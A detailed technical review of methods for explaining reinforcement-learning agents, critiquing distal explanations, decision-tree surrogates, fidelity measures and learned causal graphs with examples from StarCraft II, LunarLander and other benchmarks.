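With 1.99 barracks, the tree predicts "build barracks". The program contrasts this counterfactual value with the real value, 3, and adds the rewards to the explanation. The contrast means that the agent did not build barracks because it has three, and would have built more if it had fewer than two.

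The published definition doesn't quite produce this answer. It selects the variables that the tree tests on the way to barracks and that are also intermediate on the causal path of building barracks. That path runs from B to An to the rewards, so strictly the answer should be An, or both B and An if the whole path counts. Madumal and colleagues report B alone, which follows only if the program also discards variables whose values have not changed. That rule would be sensible, since the agent has four units in both states.

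The new answer is still much better than the earlier answer to the same question, which compared one depot with three and had nothing to do with barracks. It is about the action in the question, and it describes a state in which the agent would supposedly have chosen differently.

However, the algorithm starts from the action the agent took and never uses the action in the question to guide its search. Suppose someone asks "why not attack?" in the same state. Changing B to 1.99 leads to barracks, and changing An to 5.01 leads to a marine. Neither leads to an attack, which needs more than 18 units, so the algorithm misses the answer that the agent would have attacked with a larger army. A better search would start at the attack leaf and find the smallest change to the state that satisfies every test on the path to it, which is easy in a tree with four leaves.

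An agent can't have 1.99 barracks. Rounding to the nearest whole number happens to work here, because it gives two and the tree still predicts barracks at two. Rounding fails in the other direction, where 5.01 units becomes five, which is on the original side of the boundary. The program should take the next whole number across the boundary, which is six units. The spoken answer should also say "two or fewer" rather than "fewer than two".

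Part of the problem remains even with whole numbers. The state in LunarLander, a task in which the agent lands a small spacecraft, includes the craft's height and whether each leg is touching the ground. If the program raises the height of a landed craft and changes nothing else, the new state describes a craft in mid-air with its legs on the ground. The tree still predicts an action for this state, but a listener learns nothing useful about the agent from the prediction.

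A counterfactual also lies just across one of the tree's boundaries, where the tree is most likely to be wrong about the agent. Suppose the agent builds depots once it has two barracks, but the tree puts the change at three. The answer "with two barracks it would have built more barracks" is then false, but the mistake hardly affects the tree's average accuracy if the agent rarely has exactly two. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) reports a similar effect in surrogates built to explain a single input. Most of the test points lay farther from that input, where the surrogate agreed more closely with its target, so the average hid larger errors near it.

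Querying the trained agent would expose such a mistake, but the published algorithm consults only the tree.

### Accuracy in six domains

Madumal and colleagues compared the tree with the earlier method's structural equations on StarCraft II and five standard benchmarks: LunarLander, CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), MountainCar (driving a weak car out of a valley), Taxi (carrying passengers across a grid) and BipedalWalker (walking on two legs). The table gives the percentage of the agent's actions that each model predicted correctly, averaged over 100 episodes after training. The full-size tree has no limit on its number of leaves.

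| Domain | Variables / actions | Linear equations | Regression-tree equations | Neural-network equations | Small tree | Full-size tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 / 2 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 96.83 | 97.10 |
| MountainCar | 3 / 3 | 69.7 | 57.8 | 69.6 | 88.66 | 86.75 |
| Taxi | 4 / 6 | 68.2 | 74.2 | 67.9 | 82.44 | 86.19 |
| LunarLander | 8 / 4 | 68.4 | 63.7 | 72.1 | 72.82 | 72.91 |
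| BipedalWalker | 14 / 4 | 56.9 | 56.4 | 56.7 | 67.99 | 69.28 |
| StarCraft II | 9 / 4 | 94.7 | 91.8 | 91.4 | 97.36 | 86.04 |

The small tree beats the best equations in every domain, by 19 points in MountainCar but by less than one in LunarLander. CartPole has only two actions, which limits the tree to two leaves and therefore to one test of one variable. That test still predicted almost 97% of the agent's actions.

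The full tree raises accuracy by at most about four points, in Taxi, and lowers it by 11 in StarCraft II, where it does worse than all three kinds of equation. The likely reason is overfitting. To make every leaf pure, the tree has to reproduce random and mistaken actions from early in training that the finished agent no longer takes. Madumal and colleagues conclude that the small tree is accurate enough and easier for people to read, which seems right for these tasks.

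The comparison with the equations is less informative than it looks, because the tree was trained to output actions and the test scores actions. The equations learned to predict the values of state variables, and they yield an action only through the rule that picks the largest predicted change. Even perfect equations could fail this test, because knowing what each action does isn't enough to tell which one the agent will choose. For example, they might correctly predict that building a depot adds one depot, building barracks adds one barracks, and training a marine adds one unit. All three differences are 1, so the rule can't choose between the actions.

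So the table mainly shows that a model trained to predict actions predicts them better than a model trained for something else. It does not show that the tree's explanations are better founded, and the tree can't replace the equations for predicting an action's effects. A more demanding test would compare the tree with other models trained on the same state-action pairs.

Madumal and colleagues probably reused the scores for the equations from their earlier paper, since the two sets match to the last digit. The earlier paper lists the StarCraft II agent as trained with A2C, and the later one lists A3C, a closely related algorithm. If the agents were different, that could explain part of the gap. This matters little for a gap of 19 points, but it could account for the whole difference in LunarLander.

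The results also lack a baseline. If an agent attacks in 90% of its steps, a program that always predicts "attack" is right 90% of the time. In an extreme case, one of Qian and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man agents always took the same action, so every surrogate matched it perfectly and the scores were meaningless. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* recommends measuring how much a surrogate improves on a simple reference predictor. Without that comparison for StarCraft II, it is hard to tell how good 97.36% is.

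In BipedalWalker, the four "actions" are the forces applied at four joints. Each force can take any value in a range, but a tree with four leaves can return only four different outputs. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) suits such tasks better because it puts a small linear formula in each leaf, so the output varies smoothly with the state. Its tests also combine several variables, as in "0.4 × speed + 0.2 × angle ≤ 1", which keeps the tree small. Such tests would make the 2020 method harder to apply, because it matches each test to a single variable in the causal graph.

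### What agreement with the agent leaves open

The earlier version of the distal paper presents action-prediction accuracy as a sign of how well the model represents the problem, while the later version presents it as a measure of how faithful the surrogate is to the agent's policy. The later description is closer to the truth, but accuracy measures only one of several aspects of faithfulness.

Later work uses the same measure under the name "fidelity". For a set of states S, an agent's policy π and a surrogate π̂, it is

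F = (number of states in S where π̂(s) = π(s)) / (number of states in S)

The result depends on which states are in S. Normally these are states that the agent visits, which is reasonable for explaining what it did but less suitable for "why not" questions, which concern states that it did not visit.

The measure also gives every disagreement the same weight. Qian and colleagues fitted several kinds of surrogate to a LunarLander agent and then had each one fly the craft. A decision tree agreed with the agent in 78.0% of states but achieved 45.6% of the agent's return. Logistic regression, which scores each action with a weighted sum of the variables, agreed in 73.0% of states but achieved 198.4% of the agent's return. A few wrong actions near the ground can cause a crash, even though many wrong actions at greater height may do no harm.

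Because of this result, Qian and colleagues treat return as the main measure and fidelity as a secondary one. That suits someone who wants to replace the agent with a simpler controller, but fidelity matters more for explanation, since a surrogate that earns twice as much as the agent is evidently playing differently. A surrogate can also behave differently when it is just as successful as the agent. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree copied from a pole-balancing agent kept the pole up in all 50 test episodes, but it switched rapidly between pushing left and right, while the original agent pushed smoothly.

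#### States the agent did not visit

A surrogate that controls the task itself soon reaches states that were not in its training data, because each small error takes it further from the agent's usual course. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) studied this with about 40,000 small policies that imitate neural networks. One training method, behaviour cloning, uses only the states that the original agent visits, as the 2020 distal method does. Another, DAgger, lets the surrogate control the task, records what the original agent would have done in the states the surrogate reached, adds these examples to the data, and trains again. Surrogates trained with DAgger earned clearly more reward.

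A distal explanation never requires the tree to play the game, so accumulating errors don't directly threaten it. But a counterfactual also applies the tree to states unlike its training data, so the remedy used by Lopez-Miguel and colleagues is still relevant. They add random noise to typical states from the agent's play and record the agent's action in each altered state. Training data made this way would include examples of what the StarCraft II agent does with two barracks, even if the agent seldom has two.

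More data may call for a larger tree, which is harder to read. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes trees with about 1,800 tests at a depth of 15. Such a tree is too large to read in full, but any single decision passes through at most 15 tests. Kohler and colleagues therefore measure the time it takes to compute one action separately from the length of the whole program. An answer to "why did it build a depot?" uses only one path, so Madumal and colleagues could have limited the depth of the tree instead of the number of leaves. A tree with 16 leaves needs only four tests per decision if it is balanced. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) offers another compromise, which is to start with a large tree and remove branches step by step.

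Trees do not suit every task. Kohler and colleagues found that no type of surrogate gave the best balance of reward and simplicity on every task, and none of their small policies could solve Seaquest, an Atari game whose state has 180 variables. A tree's variables must also mean something to the person reading it. In the Ms. Pac-Man trees of Qian and colleagues, a typical test asks whether feature 13, a number that a neural network computed from the screen, is at most 0.81. A person can follow this test without learning anything about the game. The 2020 method avoids this problem because its variables have to match the labels on a hand-drawn graph.

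#### The same actions for different reasons

Two agents can act identically while relying on different information. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 neural networks to copy the same expert taxi driver. The task was to complete five jobs without running out of fuel, and the networks differed only in their random starting weights. They showed that 82 of the networks behaved identically, using software that examines every state a policy can reach. They then estimated how strongly each input affected each network's output, and the rankings differed. For example, fuel ranked second in some networks and third in others.

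Such rankings are themselves explanations and could be unreliable, but a further test did not depend on them. Gross and colleagues tested five of the 82 networks with more than five jobs. With seven jobs, the probability of success was 1.0 for one network, 0.94 for another, 0.176 for a third and zero for the other two, differences that had not shown with five jobs.

A surrogate tree for any of the 82 networks would be trained on the same states and actions if the data came from five-job games. It would therefore give the same explanations for every network, with the same accuracy score, which could be perfect. Gross and colleagues conclude that explanations are "underdetermined" here. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues more generally that incompatible explanations will score equally well if the questions used to test them can't distinguish between them.

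Pong, the video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, is a case where the hidden reason is known. The computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes an agent that reaches the maximum score while using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), a trained agent that easily beat the opponent could not return the ball once the experimenters hid the opponent from view. Maps of which parts of the screen mattered to the agent had been more reassuring, because they showed that it used the ball and both paddles.

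A decision tree fitted to this agent's ordinary games could test either the height of the ball or the height of the opponent's paddle with almost the same accuracy. If it used the ball, the explanation "it moved up because the ball was above it" would be plausible but wrong. The same could happen in StarCraft II, where the numbers of workers, depots and units all tend to grow during a game. The test "five units or fewer" might be a proxy for "early in the game" or "few depots".

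Changing one variable alone and watching the real agent would settle which it is. More replay data from ordinary games would not, because the variables would still rise together. If an agent with four units and three barracks stops building depots when someone raises only its number of units, that number affects its choice. If it stops when someone raises only the number of depots, the tree's explanation omits a variable that affects the choice. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of language models, likewise recommends testing a surrogate for its intended use. It found that a surrogate can predict another model's outputs well and still poorly indicate which inputs those outputs depend on.

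## Predicting the action that the present action enables

The decision tree explains a choice by the present state, so its explanations don't include later actions. But an agent may choose an action because it makes a later one possible, so Madumal and colleagues add another model to predict that later action. They call it the distal action and define it as the one that "depends the most on the execution of the current action". With a model of the environment, a program could look up such dependences. A model-free agent has no such model, so Madumal and colleagues approximate the distal action by training a neural network to predict it from the agent's history.

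### The recurrent network

The predictor is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time. Each item x(t) is a state together with the action the agent took in it. The network carries information forward in a list of numbers, h, which the simplest design updates at every step by

h(t) = tanh( W x(t) + U h(t−1) + b )

Training adjusts the weights W and U and the constants b. The network is "many-to-one", meaning it reads the whole sequence before it produces an output. The output consists of the distal action and its expected cumulative reward.

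The hidden layer has 10 units, so h contains 10 numbers. With nine state variables and four actions as inputs, the simplest design would have about 300 parameters, which is tiny for a neural network. Madumal and colleagues train the network in batches of 100 and note that other kinds of model could be used instead.

It is unclear how the network learns to predict reward, because the saved data contain only states and actions. In StarCraft II, a program could recover the rewards from the counts of destroyed units and buildings, which are part of the state, but the state in other tasks may not contain this information. The explanation uses only the predicted action, not the predicted reward.

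### What counts as the correct answer

Madumal and colleagues cut the agent's record into sequences that each end in one of the last actions of a causal chain. In the StarCraft II graph, that action is always an attack. The training target is the immediate next action that lies on a particular causal chain. These instructions have at least three possible readings.

Suppose the agent's recorded actions are build depot, build barracks, build depot, train marine, train marine, attack. In the hand-drawn graph, the depot's causal chain contains three actions (build depot, train marine, attack), and the marine's chain contains two (train marine, attack).

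| Correct answer | For the first depot | For the first marine |
|---|---|---|
| The action that ends the sequence | Attack | Attack |
| The next action along the chain in the graph | Train marine | Attack |
| The next recorded action that belongs to the chain | Build depot | Train marine |

If the network must predict the action that ends the sequence, the answer is always "attack" and there is nothing to learn. If it must predict the next action in the graph, a short lookup table would work just as well. The last row does require predicting what this agent will do in this game, but the answer will often be the action the agent has just taken.

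The paper's examples don't fit the last row. In one, an agent with 10 units trains a marine and the network predicts an attack. But according to the decision tree, this agent keeps training marines until it has more than 18 units, so its next recorded action would probably be to train another marine. An overview diagram in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* appears to pair a depot with a predicted attack, which fits only the first row.

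Another problem is that the published formula includes the last action of the chain in the input and uses the next action as the target. If the last action is the attack, it is already in the input, and no action on the chain is left to predict. A workable version would end each input sequence at the action to be explained and take the target from the actions that follow. This would also match how the explanation system uses the network, since someone who asks about a depot provides a history that ends with a depot.

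Madumal and colleagues report no accuracy for the recurrent network. Their table of computational results covers only the decision tree and the structural equations, both scored on predicting the agent's next action. Their experiment with people tests complete explanations, so it doesn't show how often the agent took the predicted distal action. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates three things that a user might try to predict: the agent's next action, its goal for the next handful of actions, and its final goal. A distal action usually belongs to the second category, so the tree's 97% accuracy on next actions in StarCraft II doesn't show how accurately the network predicts distal actions.

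### The definition and its filter

Formally, a minimally complete distal explanation is a tuple

(R = r, X = x, a_d)

R contains the reward variables at the end of the current action's causal chain, and r contains their values. X and x are the variables and values that the decision tree supplies for a "why not" question. The last item, a_d, is the distal action that the network predicts, subject to the condition

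a_d ∈ A ∩ A_c

where A is the set of all the agent's actions and A_c is the set of actions on the causal chain of the current action. Since A already contains every action, the condition only requires a_d to be on the chain. If it is not, the program drops the prediction and gives the rest of the explanation without it. For a "why" question, the variables from the simpler "why" definition take the place of X.

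The filter can remove irrelevant predictions. If the agent builds barracks and the network predicts a depot, the program correctly rejects the depot, because barracks do not enable depots. But the filter's accuracy depends on the hand-drawn graph, which lacks the arrow from depots to barracks, so the program also rejects the network's correct prediction of barracks when the agent builds a depot.

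The filter also allows the current action to be its own distal action, because A_c includes it. For an attack, A_c contains nothing else, so the only possible distal explanation is that the agent attacked in order to attack. The definition should require a_d to come after the current action on the chain.

### "To enable attack"

Madumal and colleagues illustrate the definition with an agent that has 10 units and trains a marine. The question is why the agent did not build barracks. The network predicts an attack, and a sentence template then produces the explanation. The table gives the two versions in slightly smoother English.

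| Without the distal action | With the distal action |
|---|---|
| Training a marine is more desirable, to have more units, because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. | The agent has fewer units than the optimal number, 18, so training a marine is more desirable, to enable an attack, because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. |

The second version adds the number 18 as well as the attack. If people do better with it, either addition could be the reason.

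The 18 is the decision tree's boundary between training marines and attacking, and nothing in the method shows that 18 units are optimal. For "why not build barracks?", the tree comparison returns 10 units against 5, because the tree predicts building barracks only when the agent has five units or fewer. The sentence leaves out the 5 and instead gives the 18, which would explain why the agent did not attack.

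The attack doesn't answer the question about barracks either. Barracks produce marines, and marines attack, so building barracks would also have helped the agent attack later. A later action can explain a choice between two options only if one of them contributes more to it.

Even as an answer to a plain "why?", the word "enable" is too strong here, because it suggests that the agent couldn't attack before. An agent with 10 units can presumably attack without an eleventh. The tree suggests that the agent tends to wait until it has more than 18, and "It is building up its army before it attacks" would describe that pattern accurately.

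### Prediction without enablement

In the strict sense, A enables B if B would have been impossible without A. In a weaker sense, A enables B if B would have been less likely without A. The weaker sense can be written as a difference between two probabilities:

E = P(B within k steps | do(A)) − P(B within k steps | do(not A))

The "do" means that someone sets the action from outside instead of waiting for the agent to choose it. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar et al., 2025) uses a difference of this form to measure how much achieving one subgoal helps an agent reach its final goal. Because the recurrent network learns from games in which the agent did A, it gives at best some information about the first probability and doesn't estimate the second.

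An example with invented numbers shows why the second probability matters. Suppose an agent builds a depot 100 times when its base still has room for many more marines, and another 100 times when the base is full. Each time, we record whether it trains a marine within the next five steps. We then replay the same situations with depots forbidden.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Marine follows the depot | Marine appears with depots forbidden | Difference |
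|---|---|---|---|
| Room for many marines | 90 of 100 | 88 of 100 | 2 points |
| No room left | 90 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 90 points |

The network could predict "train marine" with equal confidence in both situations, and the causal-chain filter would accept the prediction in both. But the depot enables the marine only when there is no room left, because in the other situation the agent was going to train one anyway.

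To measure this difference, an experimenter needs the trained agent and a game that can be restarted from a saved state:

1. Save the game just before the agent builds the depot.
2. Run many copies in which the agent builds the depot and then plays on as usual.
3. Run as many copies in which the program forbids depots for the next k steps, so that the agent has to pick another action.
4. Compare how often the agent trains a marine within k steps.

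The ban has to last for all k steps. If it ended after one, the agent might build the depot next, and the marine would arrive only slightly late. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) describes a similar problem with planners. When a person replaces one action in a plan, the planner may undo the change and return to its original plan.

If no marine appears, either the game did not allow one or the agent preferred to do something else. The experimenter can find out which by ordering a marine in the copies without a depot. If the game rejects the order, the depot satisfied a precondition, a fact that must hold before an action is possible. If the game accepts it, the depot influenced the agent's choice but did not make the marine possible. In the paper's example, the same test would be to order an attack with 10 units, which the game would presumably carry out.

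Two existing methods already include most of the steps needed to test whether one action enables another. *Causal policy ranking* (2021) compares the agent's action with randomly chosen alternatives and measures the difference in expected reward. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) substitutes a different action, follows the agent for k steps, and shows the result beside what the agent actually did. A test for enablement would record whether B happened after the original action and after each alternative.

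The test can also miss a real enabling relation. Khorasani and colleagues distinguish "AND" subgoals, which need all their prerequisites, from "OR" subgoals, which need only one. If either of two actions is enough to make B possible, forbidding one may change nothing. Supplying a single prerequisite can fail when B needs several. In their example, a craftsman needs both wood and stone to make a pickaxe, so an experiment that supplies only stone is unlikely to reveal that stone matters. Likewise, testing whether the depot enables marines is useful only if the agent already has barracks.

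Without a simulator, one could compare moments in the replay data when the agent built a depot with similar moments when it did not. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) gives a condition, called action sufficiency, under which the probabilities of rewards and next states in such data equal those under intervention. The comparison can mislead if the agent acted on information that is missing from the data and also affects what happens next.

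### Systems that already know the preconditions

An automated planner already has the later action in its plan, so it doesn't have to predict it. Fox and colleagues propose that the answer to "why did you do that?" can simply name the later action that this one allows, as when someone gets a key to open a door. The two actions may be far apart. In a plan for an electricity network, the planner reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to secure the supply during the evening peak, when demand would have been too high to reconfigure the network.

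*Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024) writes such a connection as a causal link with three parts: the action that produces a fact, the fact itself, and the action that needs it. In its example, a robot moves to a location, which makes it true that the robot is there, and it has to be there to prepare an object. The corresponding link in StarCraft II would be

⟨ build depot, a depot exists, build barracks ⟩

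A distal explanation names the present action and the action it enables, but omits the fact that connects them. If an agent builds a depot so that it can build barracks, that fact makes the explanation easy to check, because a reader can see whether a depot already existed and whether barracks require one.

Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) also models an agent that selects one action to make another's precondition true. The precondition is an intermediate goal. The causal graph represents what caused the agent's choice, so the arrow runs from the precondition to the action that will bring it about, even though the action happens first. For such an agent, "it did A to enable B" literally describes the choice. A model-free agent may not have anything that corresponds to the intermediate goal.

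Researchers still study agents with explicit goals. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) examines belief-desire-intention agents, which choose among plans based on their goals and beliefs. A designer arranges the goals and actions in a tree and specifies each action's preconditions and effects. In one example, an agent has the goal of getting coffee. To get it from the kitchen, the agent must obtain a staff card, go to the kitchen and then get the coffee. When asked why it fetched its own card, the agent lists six factors, including its goal of getting kitchen coffee, the absence of a colleague whose office has a coffee machine, and its preference for kitchen coffee over coffee from a shop.

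When asked why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, the agent answers only that its own card was available and that it prefers to use that one. It leaves out the goal of getting kitchen coffee because either card would have served that goal. Under the same rule, the StarCraft II explanation would leave out the attack when the question is about marines and barracks.

A planner can also test whether an action was necessary by planning again without it. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a warehouse plan in which a worker has to set a shelf before unloading a pallet there. The first action enables the second, but the goal might be reachable without either. An action is "perfectly justified" only if it belongs to no group of actions that the plan could omit and still reach the goal. To look for a plan in which the action is justified,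 the program repeatedly forbids one action from a redundant group and plans again. Similarly, a depot in StarCraft II may enable a marine that contributes nothing to the victory.

Sometimes the timing of an action matters more than whether it happens. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) addresses questions about timing by restricting when an action may occur, planning again, and comparing the two plans. In one example, postponing a "decelerate" action beyond the first unit of time makes the whole plan longer. Building a depot late might likewise delay the marines without preventing them, and the blocking test would miss this delay if k were large.

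### Finding preconditions with a simulator

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for finding preconditions without requiring anyone to write them down. The method needs a simulator, or some other model from which it can sample states and the results of actions. It also needs a list of concepts the user understands, such as "the agent is on a ladder", and a classifier for each concept that detects whether the concept is true in a given state.

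The method starts when a user proposes an alternative plan and one of its actions fails. The program lists every concept absent from the state where the action failed, since any of them could be the missing precondition. It then samples nearby states, for example by taking random actions, and tries the failed action in each. Whenever the action succeeds, the program deletes from the list every concept absent from that state, because the action can succeed without it.

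Suppose a StarCraft II player asks why the agent did not build barracks first, and the simulator does not allow barracks in that state. Three concepts are absent from that state: "has a depot", "has a marine" and "has at least 15 workers". The program finds another state, with one depot, no marines and 12 workers, in which it can build barracks. This rules out the marine and the 15 workers as requirements, so the depot is the only remaining candidate.

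If an agent always trains 15 workers first, its games would never contain that success, but random actions can produce it. They won't always reach the right states, though. For example, a short random walk from a base without a depot may not include building one.

If no concept is left on the list, the program reports that the user's vocabulary cannot explain the failure. The 2020 distal method lacks this useful safeguard. Because the classifiers make mistakes, the full version assigns a probability to each concept and removes one only when its probability falls below a threshold. The probability also reflects how common a concept is. If a concept is true in almost every state, its presence whenever the action succeeds is weak evidence that the action needs it.

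Sreedharan and colleagues tested the search on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and on a version of the puzzle game Sokoban in which the player must turn on a switch before pushing a box. They used 20 concepts for each Montezuma screen and 36 for Sokoban, counting negations. The search identified the correct precondition in every case. The lowest confidence was 0.511, for a very common concept in Montezuma's Revenge, but the search eliminated all the alternatives after about 100 samples. Both games were deterministic, and the authors chose the failing plans by playing the games themselves, so the results don't show how well the method would work in a long game against an opponent.

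Sreedharan and colleagues contrast their approach with the ready-made causal graphs of Madumal and colleagues, but the two approaches could work together. A simulator could show that barracks need a depot and that the agent had none before it built one. The recurrent network could then predict whether this agent is likely to build barracks soon. Together, these results would support the claim that the depot enabled barracks that the agent will probably build, which neither method can establish alone.

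Research on subgoals by Khorasani and colleagues gives an idea of how reliable learned prerequisites are in a larger task. Their agent learns to achieve subgoals, then pursues them deliberately to discover what each one makes possible. They designed the method to speed up training, but an explanation system could use the same links. In a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, the learned graph of prerequisites had on average 6.0 missing links and 6.3 false ones, compared with 4.2 missing and 15.6 false for an earlier method. False links are probably more harmful for explanation, because a missing link only leaves the listener without a distal explanation, while a false one leads the system to state confidently that one action enabled another when it did not.

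## Learning the causal graph from the agent's experience

The hand-drawn StarCraft II graph lacks an arrow from supply depots to barracks, and someone drawing a graph for a new task can easily make a similar omission. Saulières identifies the hand-crafted graph as the distal method's shortcoming. Two later methods learn a graph from recorded experience. Yu and colleagues learn how each variable depends on the previous state and action, then trace the agent's next several steps through the learned graph. CausalXRL, by Zhang and colleagues, estimates how quantities such as the number of barracks affect one another while a trained agent plays.

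### Testing each possible arrow

Yu and colleagues describe BuildMarines with six state variables (workers, marines, barracks, depots, money and game time) and one action variable, which records what the agent builds at that step, if anything. They picked these by hand because the game's interface supplies hundreds of variables, too many for their method. Every arrow in the graph runs from one of the seven variables at one step to one of the six state variables at the next. That makes 42 possible arrows, and the program tests each separately.

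The program draws an arrow from input u to output v if v depends on u given all the other inputs. In effect, it compares transitions that agree on every input except u and checks whether v still varies with u. Suppose the agent always tries to build barracks in one group of transitions, with the same money, number of workers and so on. If new barracks appear only when the agent has a depot, the program draws an arrow from depots to barracks. Exact matches are rare in real data, so the program uses a statistical test to approximate this comparison.

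Holding the other inputs fixed removes many misleading correlations. The agent builds more depots as the game goes on, so game time predicts the next number of depots well. But it adds nothing once we know the current number of depots and the action, so the learned graph has no arrow from game time to the number of depots. When Yu and colleagues skipped the tests and gave a neural network every input, game time received a weight of about 0.78 in predicting depots. An explanation based on that network would be that the agent now has four depots because the game time is 140.

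Yu and colleagues prove that the tests find the right arrows whatever policy produced the data, under two assumptions. The next values of the variables must be independent of one another given the inputs, and the data must be "faithful" to the graph, meaning that any independence in the data comes from the graph's structure rather than coincidence. In practice, the learned graph also depends on the test's threshold. A stricter threshold gives a sparser graph, which is easier to read but predicts less accurately.

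### From one graph to one graph per action

The tested graph pools all the actions. It contains an arrow from depots to barracks, but that dependence matters only when the agent tries to build barracks. An action influence model needs separate arrows for each action, but splitting the data by action before testing would leave few examples of rare actions.

Yu and colleagues instead train a network for each output that gives its parents different weights under different actions. The network turns the action into a list of numbers q, and each state variable i has its own learned list k(i). The weight of variable i is

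w(i) = exp(k(i) · q) / (1 + Σ exp(k(m) · q))

where the sum runs over all the state variables m that are parents of the output. The action itself takes the remaining weight. The program keeps an arrow under a given action only if its weight exceeds a threshold.

If the output is the number of barracks at the next time step, the exponential terms for barracks, depots and money might be 4, 3 and 2 when the agent builds barracks, and 18, 0.5 and 0.5 when it trains a marine.

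| Action (invented numbers) | Barracks now | Depots | Money | The action itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build barracks | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Train marine | 0.90 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.1, all three arrows remain for building barracks. For training a marine, only the arrow from barracks to barracks remains, which means the number of barracks doesn't change.

The weights are only a rough guide to influence, because the network multiplies each one by another learned quantity. A variable with a small weight can still matter if that quantity is large. The formula also contains no state values, so an arrow's weight is the same whether the agent has no depots or seven.

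### Following the depot to the marines

To explain an action, the program builds a chain over several steps:

1. It starts from the current state and the action. If no record of what came next is available, the model predicts the next state, the agent's policy picks the next action, and the two alternate for a fixed number of steps.
2. It makes a copy of the graph for each step, with the arrows that belong to the action taken at that step.
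3. At the first step, it drops the arrows into any variable that the action being explained does not affect.
4. It keeps every path that ends in a reward.

In the first step of the published BuildMarines example, the agent builds supply depots, and their number rises from 7 to 11 while the agent's money falls from 505 to 330. Over the next two steps, the number of barracks rises from 1 to 3 and then to 6. In the fourth step, the number of marines rises from 0 to 6, and the agent receives a reward of 6.

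This chain includes the relation missing from the hand-drawn graph, and it doesn't need a separate network to predict a distal action. The policy supplies the later actions (build barracks, build barracks again, train marines), and the arrows connect each one to what came before.

Yu and colleagues say that the agent builds depots so that it is allowed to build barracks and has room for marines. Their example makes this doubtful. Barracks require one depot, and the agent had seven depots and one barracks before it acted, so it was already allowed to build more barracks. With no marines yet, it may also have had room for six. The arrow from depots to barracks correctly reflects a rule of the game, but it appears whenever the agent builds barracks, even if the latest depots made no difference.

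Because "build nothing" is one of the available actions, the learned model could be used to simulate the same state without the new depots and check whether six marines still appear. Yu and colleagues define contrastive explanations in nearly this way. They replace the action, simulate the following steps with the model and policy, and report the differences between the two chains. This compares two possible futures, which avoids the flaw in the 2020 definition.

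The shortened explanation uses the minimally complete form of Madumal and colleagues. For the depots, the explanation is that building them eventually raises the number of marines from 0 to 6 and so earns a reward of 6. It leaves out the barracks, even though the program found them.

Generating the chain requires a learned model of the environment. Each simulated step starts from the previous prediction, so errors can accumulate. BuildMarines has no opponent, so a single most likely future is more informative there than it would be in a battle.

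The method still works for a model-free agent, because the model can be fitted after training. For LunarLander, Yu and colleagues learned the graph from 150,000 samples of a trained policy's behaviour. In BuildMarines, they trained the policy partly on the model's simulations, and they argue that sharing a model makes the explanations more faithful to the agent's intention. The shared model shaped what the agent learned, but the trained policy doesn't use it to choose actions, so a chain through the model is not a record of how the agent decided.

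### How many dependences the method recovers

Checking a learned graph requires a task whose true graph is known, so Yu and colleagues built an artificial one with five state variables and four actions, in which some pairs of variables rise together although neither affects the other. Their method correctly identified 99.3% of the action-specific dependences. Splitting the data by action scored 97.0%, and attention weights without the independence tests scored 90.0%.

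The task's equations have five inputs, five outputs and four actions, so there are 100 possible dependences between state variables, of which 26 are real. If the score counts every possibility equally, a graph with no arrows would score 74%, and the three methods make about one, three and ten mistakes per hundred. The difference between one and ten matters for explanation because a single false arrow can produce a false chain. But everything relevant is visible in this task, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work in a real game.

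### CausalXRL: effects between quantities

Zhang and colleagues developed CausalXRL for model-free agents, including agents that command many units at once. Their main example is MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which bases produce workers and barracks produce three kinds of soldier (Light, Heavy and Ranged). The agent receives 27 features for each of 256 squares. Experts replace these with quantities people can understand, such as the number of friendly Ranged units or enemy barracks.

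The program then proceeds as follows:

1. It replays games of the trained agent and saves the quantities each time any of them changes.
2. For each pair of quantities, it trains a model to predict the next change in quantity i from the present value of quantity j and the remaining quantities.
3. It makes two predictions that differ only in j. By default, j is at its average in one and a standard deviation above its average in the other. The difference is the estimated effect of j on i.
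4. It draws an arrow from j to i if the middle 95% of the estimates lies entirely above zero or entirely below it.

The predictive model uses Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), which sums the outputs of many small trees and gives a range of plausible estimates. The comparison comes from medical statistics, where a treatment effect is the difference between a patient's expected outcome with and without a treatment. Here a high number of barracks is the "treatment" and the change in the number of soldiers is the "outcome".

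The global graph pools estimates from all recorded games. The local graph uses the same trained models for a single moment and has a number on each arrow. An effect that is positive in some situations and negative in others can cancel out in the global graph, so Zhang and colleagues suggest grouping similar situations as an alternative.

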